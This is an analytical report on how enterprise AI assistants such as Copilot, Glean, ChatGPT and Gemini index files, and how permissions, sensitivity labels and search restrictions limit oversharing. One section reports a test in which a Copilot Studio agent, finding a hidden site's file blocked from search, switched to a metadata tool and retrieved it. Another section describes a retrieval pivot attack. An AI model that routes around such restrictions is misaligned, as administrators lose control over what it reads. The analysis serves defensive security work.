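Expiry dates remove access that people forget to revoke. Das and colleagues observe that staff who grant access for a short collaboration rarely take it back. If a firm's employees create 50 organisation-wide links a week and none expire, 13,000 will be live after five years. If each link lasts 60 days, the number levels off at about 430. These figures are only arithmetic, but there is a little practical experience too. The administrator who sent out the monthly lists gave students and other temporary staff an end date, after which the system removed them. He thought this worked well, although managers occasionally forgot to mention an extension and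 someone was locked out. Expiring links would not have protected the pay file, which was open through the site's permissions.

Ownership rules address the problem that arose in the fourth year of the site's history, when the only person who understood it left. A firm can require two owners for every site and pass the site to a successor when one leaves. In Syskit's survey, 47% of respondents named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern, but there is little evidence that the rule works. One university in Bauer and colleagues' study partly avoided the problem by linking its card system to the registrar's records, so that people who left lost their access automatically. The link doesn't assign a new owner to what they leave behind, and it misses anyone who moves to another department and keeps the same card.

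Owners also need guidance on how to correct their sharing settings. According to Beckerle and Martucci, a study of Facebook users found that people who received feedback on their settings without such guidance made more mistakes. An automatic email that says a site may be overshared, but not how to fix it, could have the same effect on a busy project manager.

### What tightening costs

These remedies take time. A system administrator at an organisation of about 1,000 employees told Beckerle and Martucci that meetings about access rules took a full working day each month. The people who lose access lose more time than that, and few firms measure it. In *Laissez-faire File Sharing*, Johnson, Bellovin and colleagues (2009) point to a long official report on the economics of access control that counted administrators' hours but almost none of the time other employees lose when a rule blocks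 legitimate work.

Johnson and colleagues, from Microsoft and Columbia University, argued that strict central control can make a company less secure, because people who can't share a file through the approved system share it some other way. They drew on several small studies. In one, 55 of 56 employees at an industrial research laboratory said they shared files mostly by email. In another, ten employees of the same laboratory used email in 43% of the cases they reported and a shared folder in 16%, and they used email instead when they couldn't grant somebody permission. Dalal, Nelson and colleagues interviewed ten people from different fields for *Ad-hoc Guesting* (2008) and found that the interviewees regularly bypassed secure procedures with personal email, public websites and USB sticks.

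People also email files because it is easy, so these numbers don't measure how much sharing the restrictions caused. The same objection applies to the paper's figure that stolen laptops accounted for 116 of the 570 data breaches in a public database for 2008. Some of those laptops held copies of files because the shared drive was hard to reach from home, but others would have held them anyway.

In *How Users Bypass Access Control and Why*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) collected the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company, who described their problems with access and what they had done about them. Most problems came from the slow procedure for changing permissions and from decisions made by people with too little experience. In response, employees bypassed the controls, for example by sharing passwords. The researchers concluded that the controls had reduced both the company's productivity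 and its security in practice.

Such workarounds are especially damaging to an assistant's permission check. If a director lends her password to a deputy who is waiting for access, the assistant can answer the deputy from any file the director may read, and it logs the queries under her name. If the HR officer emails the pay file to the four directors because one of them can't open the site, the figures end up in five mailboxes. Any director can forward the message, and correcting the spreadsheet's permissions later doesn't affect the copies.

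Bartsch and Sasse recommended simpler, faster procedures for changing permissions, and Johnson and colleagues would let the owner of a file decide. They built an extension for Microsoft's email program that detected when a message linked to a file that a recipient couldn't open, and offered to grant access. They hoped that owners would be willing to keep their files closed by default if they could grant access in one step. The extension often failed on Windows because a second set of permissions, which many users could neither change nor see, could override the first. But Bauer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own that supports the idea. When they gave people a more flexible way to control access themselves, those people made rules that were less permissive than before and fitted their needs better.

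## How well documents are classified and labelled

The HR officer's mistake would have mattered less if her spreadsheet had been labelled "Confidential" and the indexing program had skipped files with that label. A label can still protect a document when its ACL is wrong, because the label depends on what the document contains, while the ACL often depends on where somebody saved it. This only works if a person or a program first recognises the document as sensitive.

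### How a document gets its label

*Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data classification as the process an organisation uses to characterise its data with persistent labels. Most schemes have a few levels. Executive Order 13526 (2009) defines the US government's levels by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Officials with serious doubts about which level applies must choose the lower one. Companies often use levels such as Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted.

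The author of a document can choose its classification level. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026), in *Data Classification Practices*, demonstrate an email program in which the sender picks the level from a menu. If an attachment already has a label, the sender can't give the message a lower one. Software can also give every new document a default label, which the author can change.

In pattern matching, a program chooses each file's label instead of the author. It searches the file for text of a known form, such as a passport number, and labels the file according to what it finds. Newhouse and colleagues ran four commercial products on 25,884 files made from invented patient records, which contained up to twelve kinds of data. One product labelled 12,431 of the files "Privacy High". Another based its levels on the number of matches in a file, and gave files with private information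 labels such as "Privacy Medium". A third put everything it found under "sensitive personal". The files were the same each time, so the differences came from the products and the rules that staff had written for them.

Pattern matching also ignores context. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) notes that rule-based systems often fail to distinguish real sensitive content from placeholders and examples. A sample passport number in a training guide sets off the rule. A sensitive sentence such as "We're letting Daniel go in March" goes undetected because it contains nothing for a pattern to match.

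A trained classifier learns from documents that people have already labelled. One simple type gives each word *i* in a document a score *x*ᵢ, which is high if the word is common in that document and rare elsewhere. It then computes the probability that the document is sensitive:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

Training sets the number *b* and the weights *w*, so that "salary" might get a positive weight and "canteen" a negative one. A language model can classify a document without such training, given its text and a description of the levels.

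### What turns a label into a control

A label has no effect until a rule uses it. NIST's plan for the classification project pairs data classifications with "data handling rulesets", and Amazon Web Services' *Data classification overview* recommends baseline security controls for each level. The table shows four rules that a firm could attach to "Confidential", and what each would do if the pay file had no label.

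| Control | Rule | Pay file without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The indexing program skips Confidential files | The program indexes it |
| Search condition | The search returns Confidential chunks only to a named group | Anyone on the ACL can retrieve it |
| Encryption | Software encrypts the file so that only named people can open it | The text stays readable |
| DLP | The email program blocks Confidential attachments to outsiders | A director can send it to anyone |

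All four controls depend on the same label, so buying all of them doesn't give the firm four separate chances to catch an unlabelled file. If the indexing program holds a key to an encrypted file, it can make a readable copy, so encryption protects only the original. A software fault can also make a correct label ineffective, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot.

Labels become harder to act on when documents move between organisations. The NIST email demonstration used two invented companies. The highest level at one was "Internal Use Only", while the other had both "Very High" and "Not Publicly Releasable". Software can translate one set of labels into the other, but somebody has to decide which levels correspond.

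### How often labels are right

NIST's demonstration could have measured how accurately the products classified files, because Newhouse and colleagues knew what they had put in each one. But they left error checking outside the project's scope, and the guide's main text gives no accuracy figures. The products processed all 25,884 files, but this shows only that they could find and open the files.

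Published accuracy figures can be too high. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. Such cables often still contain traces of the official marking, so a classifier can score well by finding these traces without learning to recognise sensitive content. The researchers removed three kinds of leftover marking before testing. This step matters to a firm because the files it most needs to classify have no markings.

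A classifier can also do well in one office and badly in another. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) concerns officials who answer freedom-of-information requests and may withhold internal advice given before a decision. It cites earlier classifiers whose performance fluctuated when they had learned from another reviewer's decisions or another office's records. Offices use different vocabulary. Reviewers may also disagree about what is sensitive, as the engineer disagreed with the answer key in the Korean car study, so a classifier may be unable to match them all.

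Disagreement is easy to overlook when sensitive files are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 1,000 files as sensitive, and only five of those files are the same. They agree on 990 files, or 99%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.99 and *p*ₑ is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so κ is only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

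*Privacy Conductor* has the most detailed recent results for language models. Its researchers labelled 105 documents from an invented clinic by hand, then asked six models, in seven configurations, to label the same documents. Each label included a sensitivity tier, such as "clinical" or "financial", and a list of the roles allowed to read the document. The models got the tier right for 78 to 86% of documents, but one configuration reproduced the list of roles for only 23%.

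The gap makes sense because a blood test report is plainly clinical, but it doesn't show whether the clinic lets its billing staff read such reports. The clinic decides that, so a model can't find the answer by reading the report more carefully. Larger models, more reasoning and majority votes didn't solve the problem.

The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers sent the same documents with an identical request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. This result doesn't depend on the researchers' own labels being correct. A firm that labels its files only once with such a model would enforce some access decisions that might have been different on another run.

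In a further test on 214 disclosures from court cases about American health privacy law, the most accurate configuration was right 87.8% of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. A program that allowed every disclosure would have been right 90.7% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier blocks prohibited disclosures.

### One sensitive file in a hundred

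The same problem is much larger in a company's file store. Suppose a firm has 1,000,000 files, of which 10,000 are sensitive. Its classifier has a recall of 90%, so it flags 9,000 of the sensitive files and misses 1,000. It also has a false-positive rate of 2%, so it wrongly flags 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless files. Only 31% of the 28,800 flags are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of files that are sensitive, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

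precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The classifier labels about 97.9% of files correctly, but labelling every file harmless would be correct for about 99%. Its precision is low because harmless files outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1, so its small error rate on harmless files produces more false flags than correct ones. On an HR site where one file in ten is sensitive, 83% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

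Checking the 28,800 flagged files at one minute each would take one person 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. The review would remove the false alarms but find none of the 1,000 missed files. If the firm skipped the review and excluded every flagged file from the index, its assistant would lose access to 19,800 harmless documents. Staff who often see "Confidential" on routine documents such as canteen notices may also stop taking the label seriously.

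*To Redact, or not to Redact?* argues that recall matters more than precision, because failing to withhold something sensitive can do much more harm than withholding too much. But false flags increase quickly as recall rises. Suppose the firm made its classifier more cautious, so that it caught 99% of sensitive files but wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. It would miss 100 sensitive files instead of 1,000, but 99,000 of its 108,900 flags would be wrong.

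### Wrong labels in the index

Whether a wrong label leads to a leak depends on what else the system checks. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested this on systems that search in two steps. These systems first find chunks by similarity, then fetch other chunks that mention the same people, suppliers or products. In one example, an engineer's search finds a permitted document about a login service. The service depends on a supplier called CloudCorp, which also appears in another company's confidential incident reports, so the second step fetches those too.

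Only the first step checked permissions. With 1,000 invented documents belonging to four tenants, 95.4% of 350 ordinary questions brought forbidden material into the context. The rate was 69.5% for 50,000 Enron emails and 8.5% for companies' annual reports. Thornton then checked the owner and sensitivity level of everything the second step fetched, which reduced the rate to zero on all three collections.

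That check depends on correct labels, so Thornton tested it with some labels corrupted. One test randomly changed the sensitivity level of up to 5% of the items. In another, an attacker planted documents and forged the owner's name on them, at rates of up to 10%. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the defence as vulnerable when 5 to 10% of labels are corrupted, but the March 2026 version of Thornton's paper reports no leaks in either test.

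The result is less reassuring than it seems. The random changes did not affect the owner labels, which kept one company's documents from another. The forgeries affected only the attacker's own documents, so no confidential document gained a false label. Neither test covers a case like the pay file, which belongs to Tom's own firm, so an owner label would not stop him from seeing it.

Some wrong sensitivity labels should cause leaks within one company. If 1,000 chunks are Confidential and 5% of them get one of the three other levels at random, about 33 become Public or Internal, and staff without clearance can retrieve them. Thornton doesn't explain whether the test counted leaks by the original or the corrupted labels. If it used the corrupted labels, it would have treated those chunks as permitted and missed the leaks.

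Thornton agrees that targeted forgery could defeat the check if people can choose the labels for the documents they upload. The paper recommends that the system assign labels itself, sign them cryptographically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and regularly compare them with the original records.

### What to do with files that have no label

A firm also has to choose whether its rules allow access to unlabelled files (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Suppose 1% of a firm's 1,000,000 files are sensitive, and 60% of both sensitive and harmless files are labelled. Failing open would leave 4,000 sensitive files unprotected, while failing closed would protect them but also withhold 396,000 harmless ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, where only 12.5% of labels were missing, the drawback of failing closed was much smaller.

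In Thornton's experiment, the names that link documents, such as "CloudCorp", had no owner label because they belonged to no single company. The added check treated a missing owner as forbidden and removed every name from the results, which reduced the number of permitted items per question from 94 to 56. Removing the names did little for security, because the check could have removed other companies' documents by their own owner labels. Thornton suggests labelling each name with all the companies whose documents mention it, which would let the system keep the useful ones.

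The better policy depends on how many unlabelled files are sensitive and how much each mistake costs. If a share *s* of unlabelled files is sensitive, exposing one costs *L*, and withholding a harmless one costs *W*, failing closed is cheaper when

*sL* > (1 − *s*)*W*

If 1% of unlabelled files are sensitive, failing closed is justified only if exposing a sensitive file does more than 99 times as much harm as withholding one that isn't sensitive. If half are sensitive, exposure only has to do more harm than withholding. A firm could therefore fail closed on its HR site and fail open on a site full of product brochures. This policy would still miss a pay file saved on an old project site. To catch such files as they are saved, the firm could hold back every new file, on any site, until a classifier has scanned it. This would delay new documents but leave existing ones searchable.

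Default labels can defeat either policy. If software marks every new file "Internal", the firm can report that all its files are labelled, but a rule that blocks unlabelled files will never block anything. Thornton's Enron collection, which was labelled by keyword, probably has a similar problem. "Public" was meant for company-wide announcements and "Internal" for ordinary departmental email, yet 92% of the emails were labelled Public and 0.3% Internal. Company-wide announcements are unlikely to make up so much of the collection, so most emails probably matched no keyword and became Public by default. A separate label for unchecked files would avoid this confusion.

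### Whether checking in advance helps

One objection to curation is that it only moves a difficult judgement from the answer to the label. A model that can't reliably tell whether an answer is safe to release may be no better at deciding whether a document is safe to index. *Privacy Conductor* supports this objection for labels that specify who may read a document. It concludes that accountable people should write the access policy, which software then enforces.

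Still, labelling documents can be safer than filtering answers, even at the same error rate. Suppose people who shouldn't see Priya's salary ask fifty questions that retrieve it. If a filter on the answers misses 1% of leaks, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one answer reveals the salary is 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If a labelling process has a 1% chance of mislabelling the pay file, there is a 1% chance that all fifty answers reveal it. The expected number of leaks is 0.5 in both cases, but one leak is enough to expose the salary, so the label protects Priya better. Even a 10% chance of a wrong label would be safer here. The advantage shrinks if the filter tends to repeat its mistakes, because the chance of at least one leak is then closer to 1%.

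A firm can also check labels before anyone asks a question, but it can't check every future answer in advance. In the base-rate example, reviewers can find the false alarms by going through the flagged files, but the missed files are much harder to find because there are only 1,000 among the 971,200 unflagged files. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged files would have a 36% chance of containing none of the missed files, and a reviewer would have to read about 2,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

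Planting test files takes less work as a way to estimate the classifier's recall. If the firm hides 300 known sensitive files among the rest and the classifier finds 270, the estimated recall is 90%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. The estimate holds only if the planted files are as hard to recognise as the real ones, and invented patient records with neatly formatted numbers are probably easier. Newhouse and colleagues recommend trying a scheme on a small set of files first and recording each version and its results. With those records, the firm can see when a change to one rule has removed labels from thousands of files.

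People can also divide the work with a model. *Privacy Conductor*'s clinic had 105 documents but only 21 document types and nine sets of permitted roles. If the clinic's managers decided who may read each type, they would have 21 decisions to make and check, and the model would only have to recognise each document's type. Judging by the 14 to 22% of tiers that the models got wrong, it would still make mistakes, but a person could check the types it assigned against the text.

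A correct label can become wrong over time. A company's annual results are secret until it publishes them, and a harmless project page becomes sensitive when someone pastes a salary table into it. The company therefore has to rescan files whenever their contents change and set an end date on labels that protect temporary secrets.

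## Tests of indexing restrictions in workplace assistants

Correcting permissions and labels across a million files can take months, and many firms want to use an assistant before that work is finished. Vendors therefore offer settings that temporarily narrow what an assistant can search. Microsoft documents its settings for Copilot in the most detail. Copilot's index of SharePoint files leaves out Excel, so in this comparison the HR officer's pay review is a Word document, saved on the same open project site.

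### Four restrictions in Copilot

Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes the broadest restriction, an allow list. An administrator picks up to 100 sites, and organisation-wide search and Copilot leave out most other sites. A hub site, which ties related sites together, counts as one entry however many sites belong to it, so the list can cover far more than 100 sites. In Microsoft's example, the owner of a little-known budgeting site never set its permissions properly, so Alex, a marketing specialist, gets an answer from that site when he asks Copilot about budgets. Once the administrator turns on the allow list and leaves the budgeting site off it, Copilot no longer uses that site to answer him.

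Even with the allow list, users can find their own files, files shared with them directly, files they have viewed or edited, and files on sites they visit often. The project site holds both the pay review and the user guide for the payroll software, so Copilot could still find the review for an employee who often visits the site to read the guide.

Restricted Content Discovery is instead a deny list. When an administrator marks a site, its files disappear from organisation-wide search and Copilot. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that the files remain in the index, where tools for legal searches and automatic labelling still need them, and that their permissions don't change. People can still search within the site, and Copilot can still summarise a file they have open in Word.

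Until recently, users could also find files on a hidden site if they had used them lately. Microsoft (2026) announced the end of that exception in a July notice and later gave late September as the end of the rollout (Microsoft, 2026). The change protects the pay review better, but it also stops the directors from finding it through Copilot, even if they opened it that morning.

Restricted Access Control limits a site to as many as ten named groups. According to Microsoft, people outside those groups can't open anything on the site, even with an old link or a direct permission. Members of the groups still need permission for the file itself. If *P* is the set of people with permission and *G* the set of people in the groups, the readers are

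*P* ∩ *G*

At the firm, *P* includes all 400 employees because of the mistaken "everyone" grant. If the administrator names only the Pay Review group, *G* has five members, and those five can read the file. The mistaken grant remains but no longer has any effect. But the restriction covers the whole site, so everyone else also loses access to the user guide.

Administrators can also exclude files by label, using a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential", wherever it is in SharePoint. Microsoft says that Copilot doesn't read the contents of such a file but may still list it among an answer's citations. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), a post on the independent blog Office 365 for IT Pros, reports instead that users saw no trace of the document. The difference matters because a file name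 like "Redundancies in March" reveals confidential information by itself.

The DLP rule doesn't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or files that users upload with their questions. It originally applied only to files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage. In *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, Microsoft announces that it will extend the rule to files stored elsewhere, including on a user's own computer.

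The table applies each restriction to the pay review, assuming that the file has a "Confidential" label.

| Restriction | Tom asks Copilot | Tom goes to the site and opens the file | A director asks Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow list that omits the site | Finds it only if he often visits the site or has used the file | Succeeds | Finds it if she has used the file recently |
| Hidden site | Doesn't find it | Succeeds | Doesn't find it |
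| Site limited to the Pay Review group | No access | Fails | Finds it |
| DLP rule on the label | Doesn't read it | Succeeds | Doesn't read it |

The file stays in the index under all of these settings. The allow list and the hidden site change what a search returns, the DLP rule acts on what the search has found, and only the group limit changes who may read the file.

### How other assistants restrict what they search

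Glean, which builds its own index of a customer's files, applies its lists earlier. Glean's *Crawl restrictions* describes an allow list and a deny list that control which SharePoint sites the indexing program copies, with the deny list taking precedence. Administrators can also exclude files by label. But Glean also runs live searches of Microsoft 365, and the label exclusions don't apply to them. A file that Glean never indexed can still appear in an answer if the user has access to it.

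One administrator's allow list can also override another's decision to keep a site out of search results. Glean normally follows the SharePoint setting that excludes a site, but it will index the site anyway if the site is on Glean's allow list. Users still need permission to read what it finds.

ChatGPT searches SharePoint live through the user's own account. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* says that administrators can limit it to approved sites and exclude files by label, and that both restrictions still apply when a user pastes a direct link, which a search filter alone would miss. But a firm has to rely on OpenAI to enforce these restrictions, because ChatGPT's live search doesn't support the Microsoft permission that confines an outside program to selected sites. The firm must therefore let ChatGPT read any file the user can read.

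Google offers DLP rules for Gemini in its office software that block Google Drive files by label or by content, such as a US social security number. A content rule can catch an unlabelled file, which Copilot's rule for files can't, but it can miss sensitive content that doesn't match its pattern. The rules don't cover Gemini Enterprise or Gemini in Chrome, so a firm that uses several versions of Gemini could block a file in one and leave it available in another.

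According to Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data*, the owner of a Drive file can also stop Gemini from reading it by preventing the user from downloading, copying and printing it. The HR officer, who knows how sensitive her file is, could therefore keep it from Tom's assistant without asking an administrator. Tom could still open the file and read it.

### An agent that found a hidden file

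Two Microsoft 365 specialists, Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov, tested whether hiding a site also hides it from software agents (Heil, 2026, *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents*). They hid a SharePoint site containing two Word documents and searched for a distinctive keyword, using an account with full access to both documents. Organisation-wide search, Copilot Chat and Copilot Search found nothing. A search from within the site found the file, as Microsoft documents.

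They then asked about the keyword through an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants. The agent had the hidden site as its knowledge source, and it took these steps:

1. It ran a keyword search, which returned nothing.
2. It ran a search by meaning, which also returned nothing.
3. It tried variations, without success.
4. It switched to a tool that filters SharePoint files by their metadata, and listed the site's files by modification date.
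5. It found the file in that list, analysed it and returned a summary with citations.

Heil stresses that nobody told the agent to try another route. However, the site had been set as the agent's knowledge source, and without that pointer the agent might never have listed the site's files. The test covered one organisation, one account and two documents, so it can't show how often this happens. But a single success is enough to show that hiding a site doesn't close every route to it.

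The agent didn't violate any permissions, because the user was allowed to open the file. Tom likewise has permission to open the pay review. Kusenberg and Karafilov did not test a site open to a whole firm, and Heil treats the risk on such a site as a hypothesis for each firm to check.

In the earlier proof, *A*(Tom) stands for the documents Tom may read. Denying him access to the pay review removes it from *A*(Tom), so the file store refuses any program that requests the file on his behalf, including future tools. Hiding the site changes the results of certain searches but leaves *A*(Tom) unchanged. Each search tool has to apply the hiding rule separately, and in this test one setting, SharePoint as a knowledge source, gave the agent at least three tools.

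Administrators could easily expect the setting to do more than it does. In their slides *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft managers Ke and Minasyan (2026) describe it as a control "to exclude sites from Copilot and Agents". *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, published by the IT news site Petri, goes further and says that it keeps risky sites out of Copilot's indexing "entirely", which Microsoft's documentation contradicts. The misunderstanding could affect many firms. John cites Microsoft data showing that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with little or no programming.

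Heil recommends correcting the permissions, and limiting a site to named groups if it has to stay closed in the meantime. He also suggests giving an agent the same prompt from three accounts, belonging to its maker, an ordinary member of the site and somebody without access. A test from the maker's account alone wouldn't show what the agent tells everyone else.

### Microsoft's comparison with its rivals

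Microsoft's warning about synced permissions came from *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, its comparison of Copilot with the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The results date from 18 May 2026. The testers gave each assistant the same request, "Summarize" followed by a file's name and link, and varied the file's permissions, label and site settings. They report eleven conditions, six of which appear here.

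| Condition | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Sensitive content, no label | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Label, with a DLP rule against Copilot | Blocked | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Encrypted, and the user has access | Reads it | Can't decrypt it | Can't decrypt it | Can't decrypt it |
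| Hidden site, file not used recently | Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it |
| Site limited to groups that exclude the user | No access | No access | No access | Gives a brief summary from search metadata |

The four assistants behaved similarly in six of the eleven conditions. Microsoft gives the most emphasis to the DLP result, in which the three rivals read a file that Copilot could not. But the rule in that test applied only to Copilot, because Microsoft's documentation says that selecting Copilot as the location for a DLP policy disables every other location. Microsoft doesn't report testing the rivals' own label exclusions, such as the ones OpenAI now documents. The result is still a useful warning to firms that let staff use two assistants, because they have to set up each restriction twice.

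A different test is more damaging to Copilot's rivals. An encrypted file was open in Excel, with a label that prohibited extracting its contents. The ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised the contents anyway, while Copilot refused. The restriction was set on the file and did not name any assistant. The Gemini product had no comparable access to the file.

Some of Microsoft's findings are harder to interpret. Claude couldn't decrypt an encrypted file, but it could decrypt a "content preview" when testers added a DLP rule against Copilot. A rule against Copilot shouldn't let Claude read more, so the two files may have differed in some other way, or Claude may behave inconsistently. Knowing how many times Microsoft ran each test would help to distinguish these explanations, but Microsoft doesn't report this.

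Claude's summary of a file on a restricted site may simply have repeated what Microsoft's search returned. According to Microsoft's documentation at the time, such files could still appear in search results for people who had permission for the file but were outside the site's named groups. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that its search would start applying the group limits too.

Microsoft openly states its interest, describing data leaving its systems as "a business risk for Microsoft and its customers". It chose the test conditions, most of which concern its own controls, and it recommends Copilot as the safer product. This interest is no reason to reject the individual results, since some are unfavourable to Copilot, such as its reading of the unlabelled sensitive file. The larger limitation is that every request named the file. Tom never asked for the pay review, and this comparison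 can't show which assistant would be most likely to bring it up in answer to an ordinary question.

### What exclusion costs

A restriction that keeps a document out of one answer also keeps it out of every answer it would have improved. Microsoft warns that overusing hidden sites leaves Copilot with less material and leads to "inaccurate or incomplete results". Glean's *Permissions and security controls* likewise warns that restricting content can make the product less useful. Neither company quantifies the effect. The closest measurement comes from Sibo Liu's experiment, where keeping a separate memory for each conversation cut recall by about a quarter, but that was a much cruder form of separation. A firm could measure the effect itself by asking a hundred real questions with known answers before and after it turns on a restriction.

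Users may not realise that anything is missing. When the allow list is on, Microsoft shows them a message saying that their organisation has kept Copilot from accessing certain sites. The message warns them that answers could be incomplete, but they can't tell from it which ones are.

In 2024, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tried Microsoft's Copilot in a project with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. NTNU was a customer, so its account is more independent than Microsoft's. It planned the pilot on the assumption that Copilot inherently collects personal information from an organisation's internal systems. NTNU published its findings that June, and Datatilsynet (2024) published a report in November on what happens when an organisation switches Copilot on.

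*Norwegian Report*, a summary by the think tank DataEthics.eu, says the first of NTNU's eight conclusions was that Copilot works very well for people who already understand what they are asking it to do. Such people are also the most likely to notice when an answer leaves out last year's policy, while a new employee probably wouldn't notice. This is an inference from the pilot, which did not measure it. NTNU's *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) describes itself as a snapshot from a limited group of testers over a limited period, not a scientific report.

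NTNU also had to prepare for an assistant more than once. NTNU's *Copilot*, a guide for its staff and students, says that Copilot Chat would be unavailable to employees from 19 March 2026 until the university had completed new privacy and security assessments. Withholding the assistant altogether is the most reliable restriction, but users also lose the most answers.

An allow list also creates work, because somebody has to check each site before adding it. Microsoft's list was limited to 100 sites when it was introduced. *Microsoft Announces Restricted SharePoint Search* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) described the reason for this limit as unclear and predicted that many organisations would find it difficult to choose the sites.

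An invented example shows why the list tends to grow. Suppose a company has 5,000 sites, and the most useful one answers twice as many questions as the second, three times as many as the third, and so on. The share of questions that the best *n* sites can answer is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/5,000)

The best 100 sites, 2% of the total, would answer 57% of questions. That is a large share for 100 checks, but staff would still find nothing for the other 43%, and they would complain. The next 100 sites would add less than eight percentage points. Reaching 90% would take about 2,000 sites, which is roughly a year's work for one person if each site takes an hour to check. Copilot's exceptions for a user's own and recent files would make the gaps smaller, but users need the least help finding those files.

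A company can grant Glean's indexing program access to one site at a time, but Glean rates the work this takes as "Very High". A Microsoft administrator has to approve every site and subsite, and somebody also has to enter each one in Glean. With this setup, Glean loses Microsoft's data on which files people use, so it may rank even the permitted files less well.

Admitting sites to the index by address pattern saves work but weakens the check. Where Glean has enabled the feature, an administrator can admit every site whose address begins with "project-". The rule would also admit project sites that staff create next year, which nobody has reviewed, and possibly the one with the pay file. Mistakes in editing the list can be worse, because Glean treats an empty allow list as no restriction. An administrator who uploads a blank file could open every site that no other rule excludes.

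Vendors also add some pressure to deploy quickly. In *Copilot Oversharing Guidance Community Call* (2025), an invitation to companies that sell and install its products, Microsoft says that accidental access to confidential data often forces IT departments to slow or pause a deployment. It promises that better controls can sometimes allow deployment across a whole organisation in two to four weeks. The invented company would need twelve or thirteen people working full time to check 2,000 sites in four weeks. Checking only the sites that reports identify as riskiest would take less time but leave the others unchecked.

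Microsoft is withdrawing the allow list. Its *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) says that customers could no longer turn it on after 31 July 2026 and that it will stop working after 31 January 2027. Microsoft won't convert existing lists, so sites that a list excluded may become searchable again unless the administrator acts.

The recommended replacement for the allow list is a deny list, Restricted Content Discovery, which Microsoft describes as more granular and scalable. With a deny list, a forgotten site like the old project site stays searchable until an administrator identifies it as a risk. Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, points out that SharePoint's ordinary licences include the allow list, but its replacement is part of a separate set of management tools. Microsoft includes those tools once an organisation has at least one Copilot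 licence, so any extra cost would fall mainly on firms that use the allow list without Copilot.

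## Incidents in deployed retrieval systems

A restriction on what an assistant may process protects a document only while the vendor's software applies the restriction correctly. In early 2026, Microsoft's software failed to apply customers' data loss prevention (DLP) rules to some emails labelled "Confidential".

### Labelled emails in Copilot's answers

Microsoft acknowledged the fault in a customer notice dated 3 February. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the cause as a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Items in other folders seem to have stayed protected. Customers had reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Fox News dates the start of the fault to 21 January, but it must have existed before anyone could report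 it. According to TechInformed, public copies of the notice omit when the defect arose, how many organisations it affected and how many emails Copilot processed.

Probably nobody used this fault to read anything they couldn't already read. Copilot searches with the user's own permissions, and Microsoft told Fox News that the emails were "authored by a user and stored within their Draft and Sent Items". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the sent messages presumably included whole threads, with emails from other people. But the user had normally received those emails too. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), attributes "privacy breaches" to the fault, but Microsoft didn't confirm any.

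TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that firms had forbidden the assistant to process these emails, regardless of the user's clearance. Such a rule is useful because it can keep an employee's salary out of a director's all-staff email, even if the director is allowed to see the salary. Microsoft's account leaves unclear whether any labelled email reached a wider audience this way.

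Tighter permissions would not have helped, because people need access to their own sent mail. Leaving labelled emails out of the index would have prevented the failure despite the faulty rule, though the indexing program could contain the same kind of mistake. The advantage of exclusion is that a firm with its own index can check it for labelled emails before anyone asks a question.

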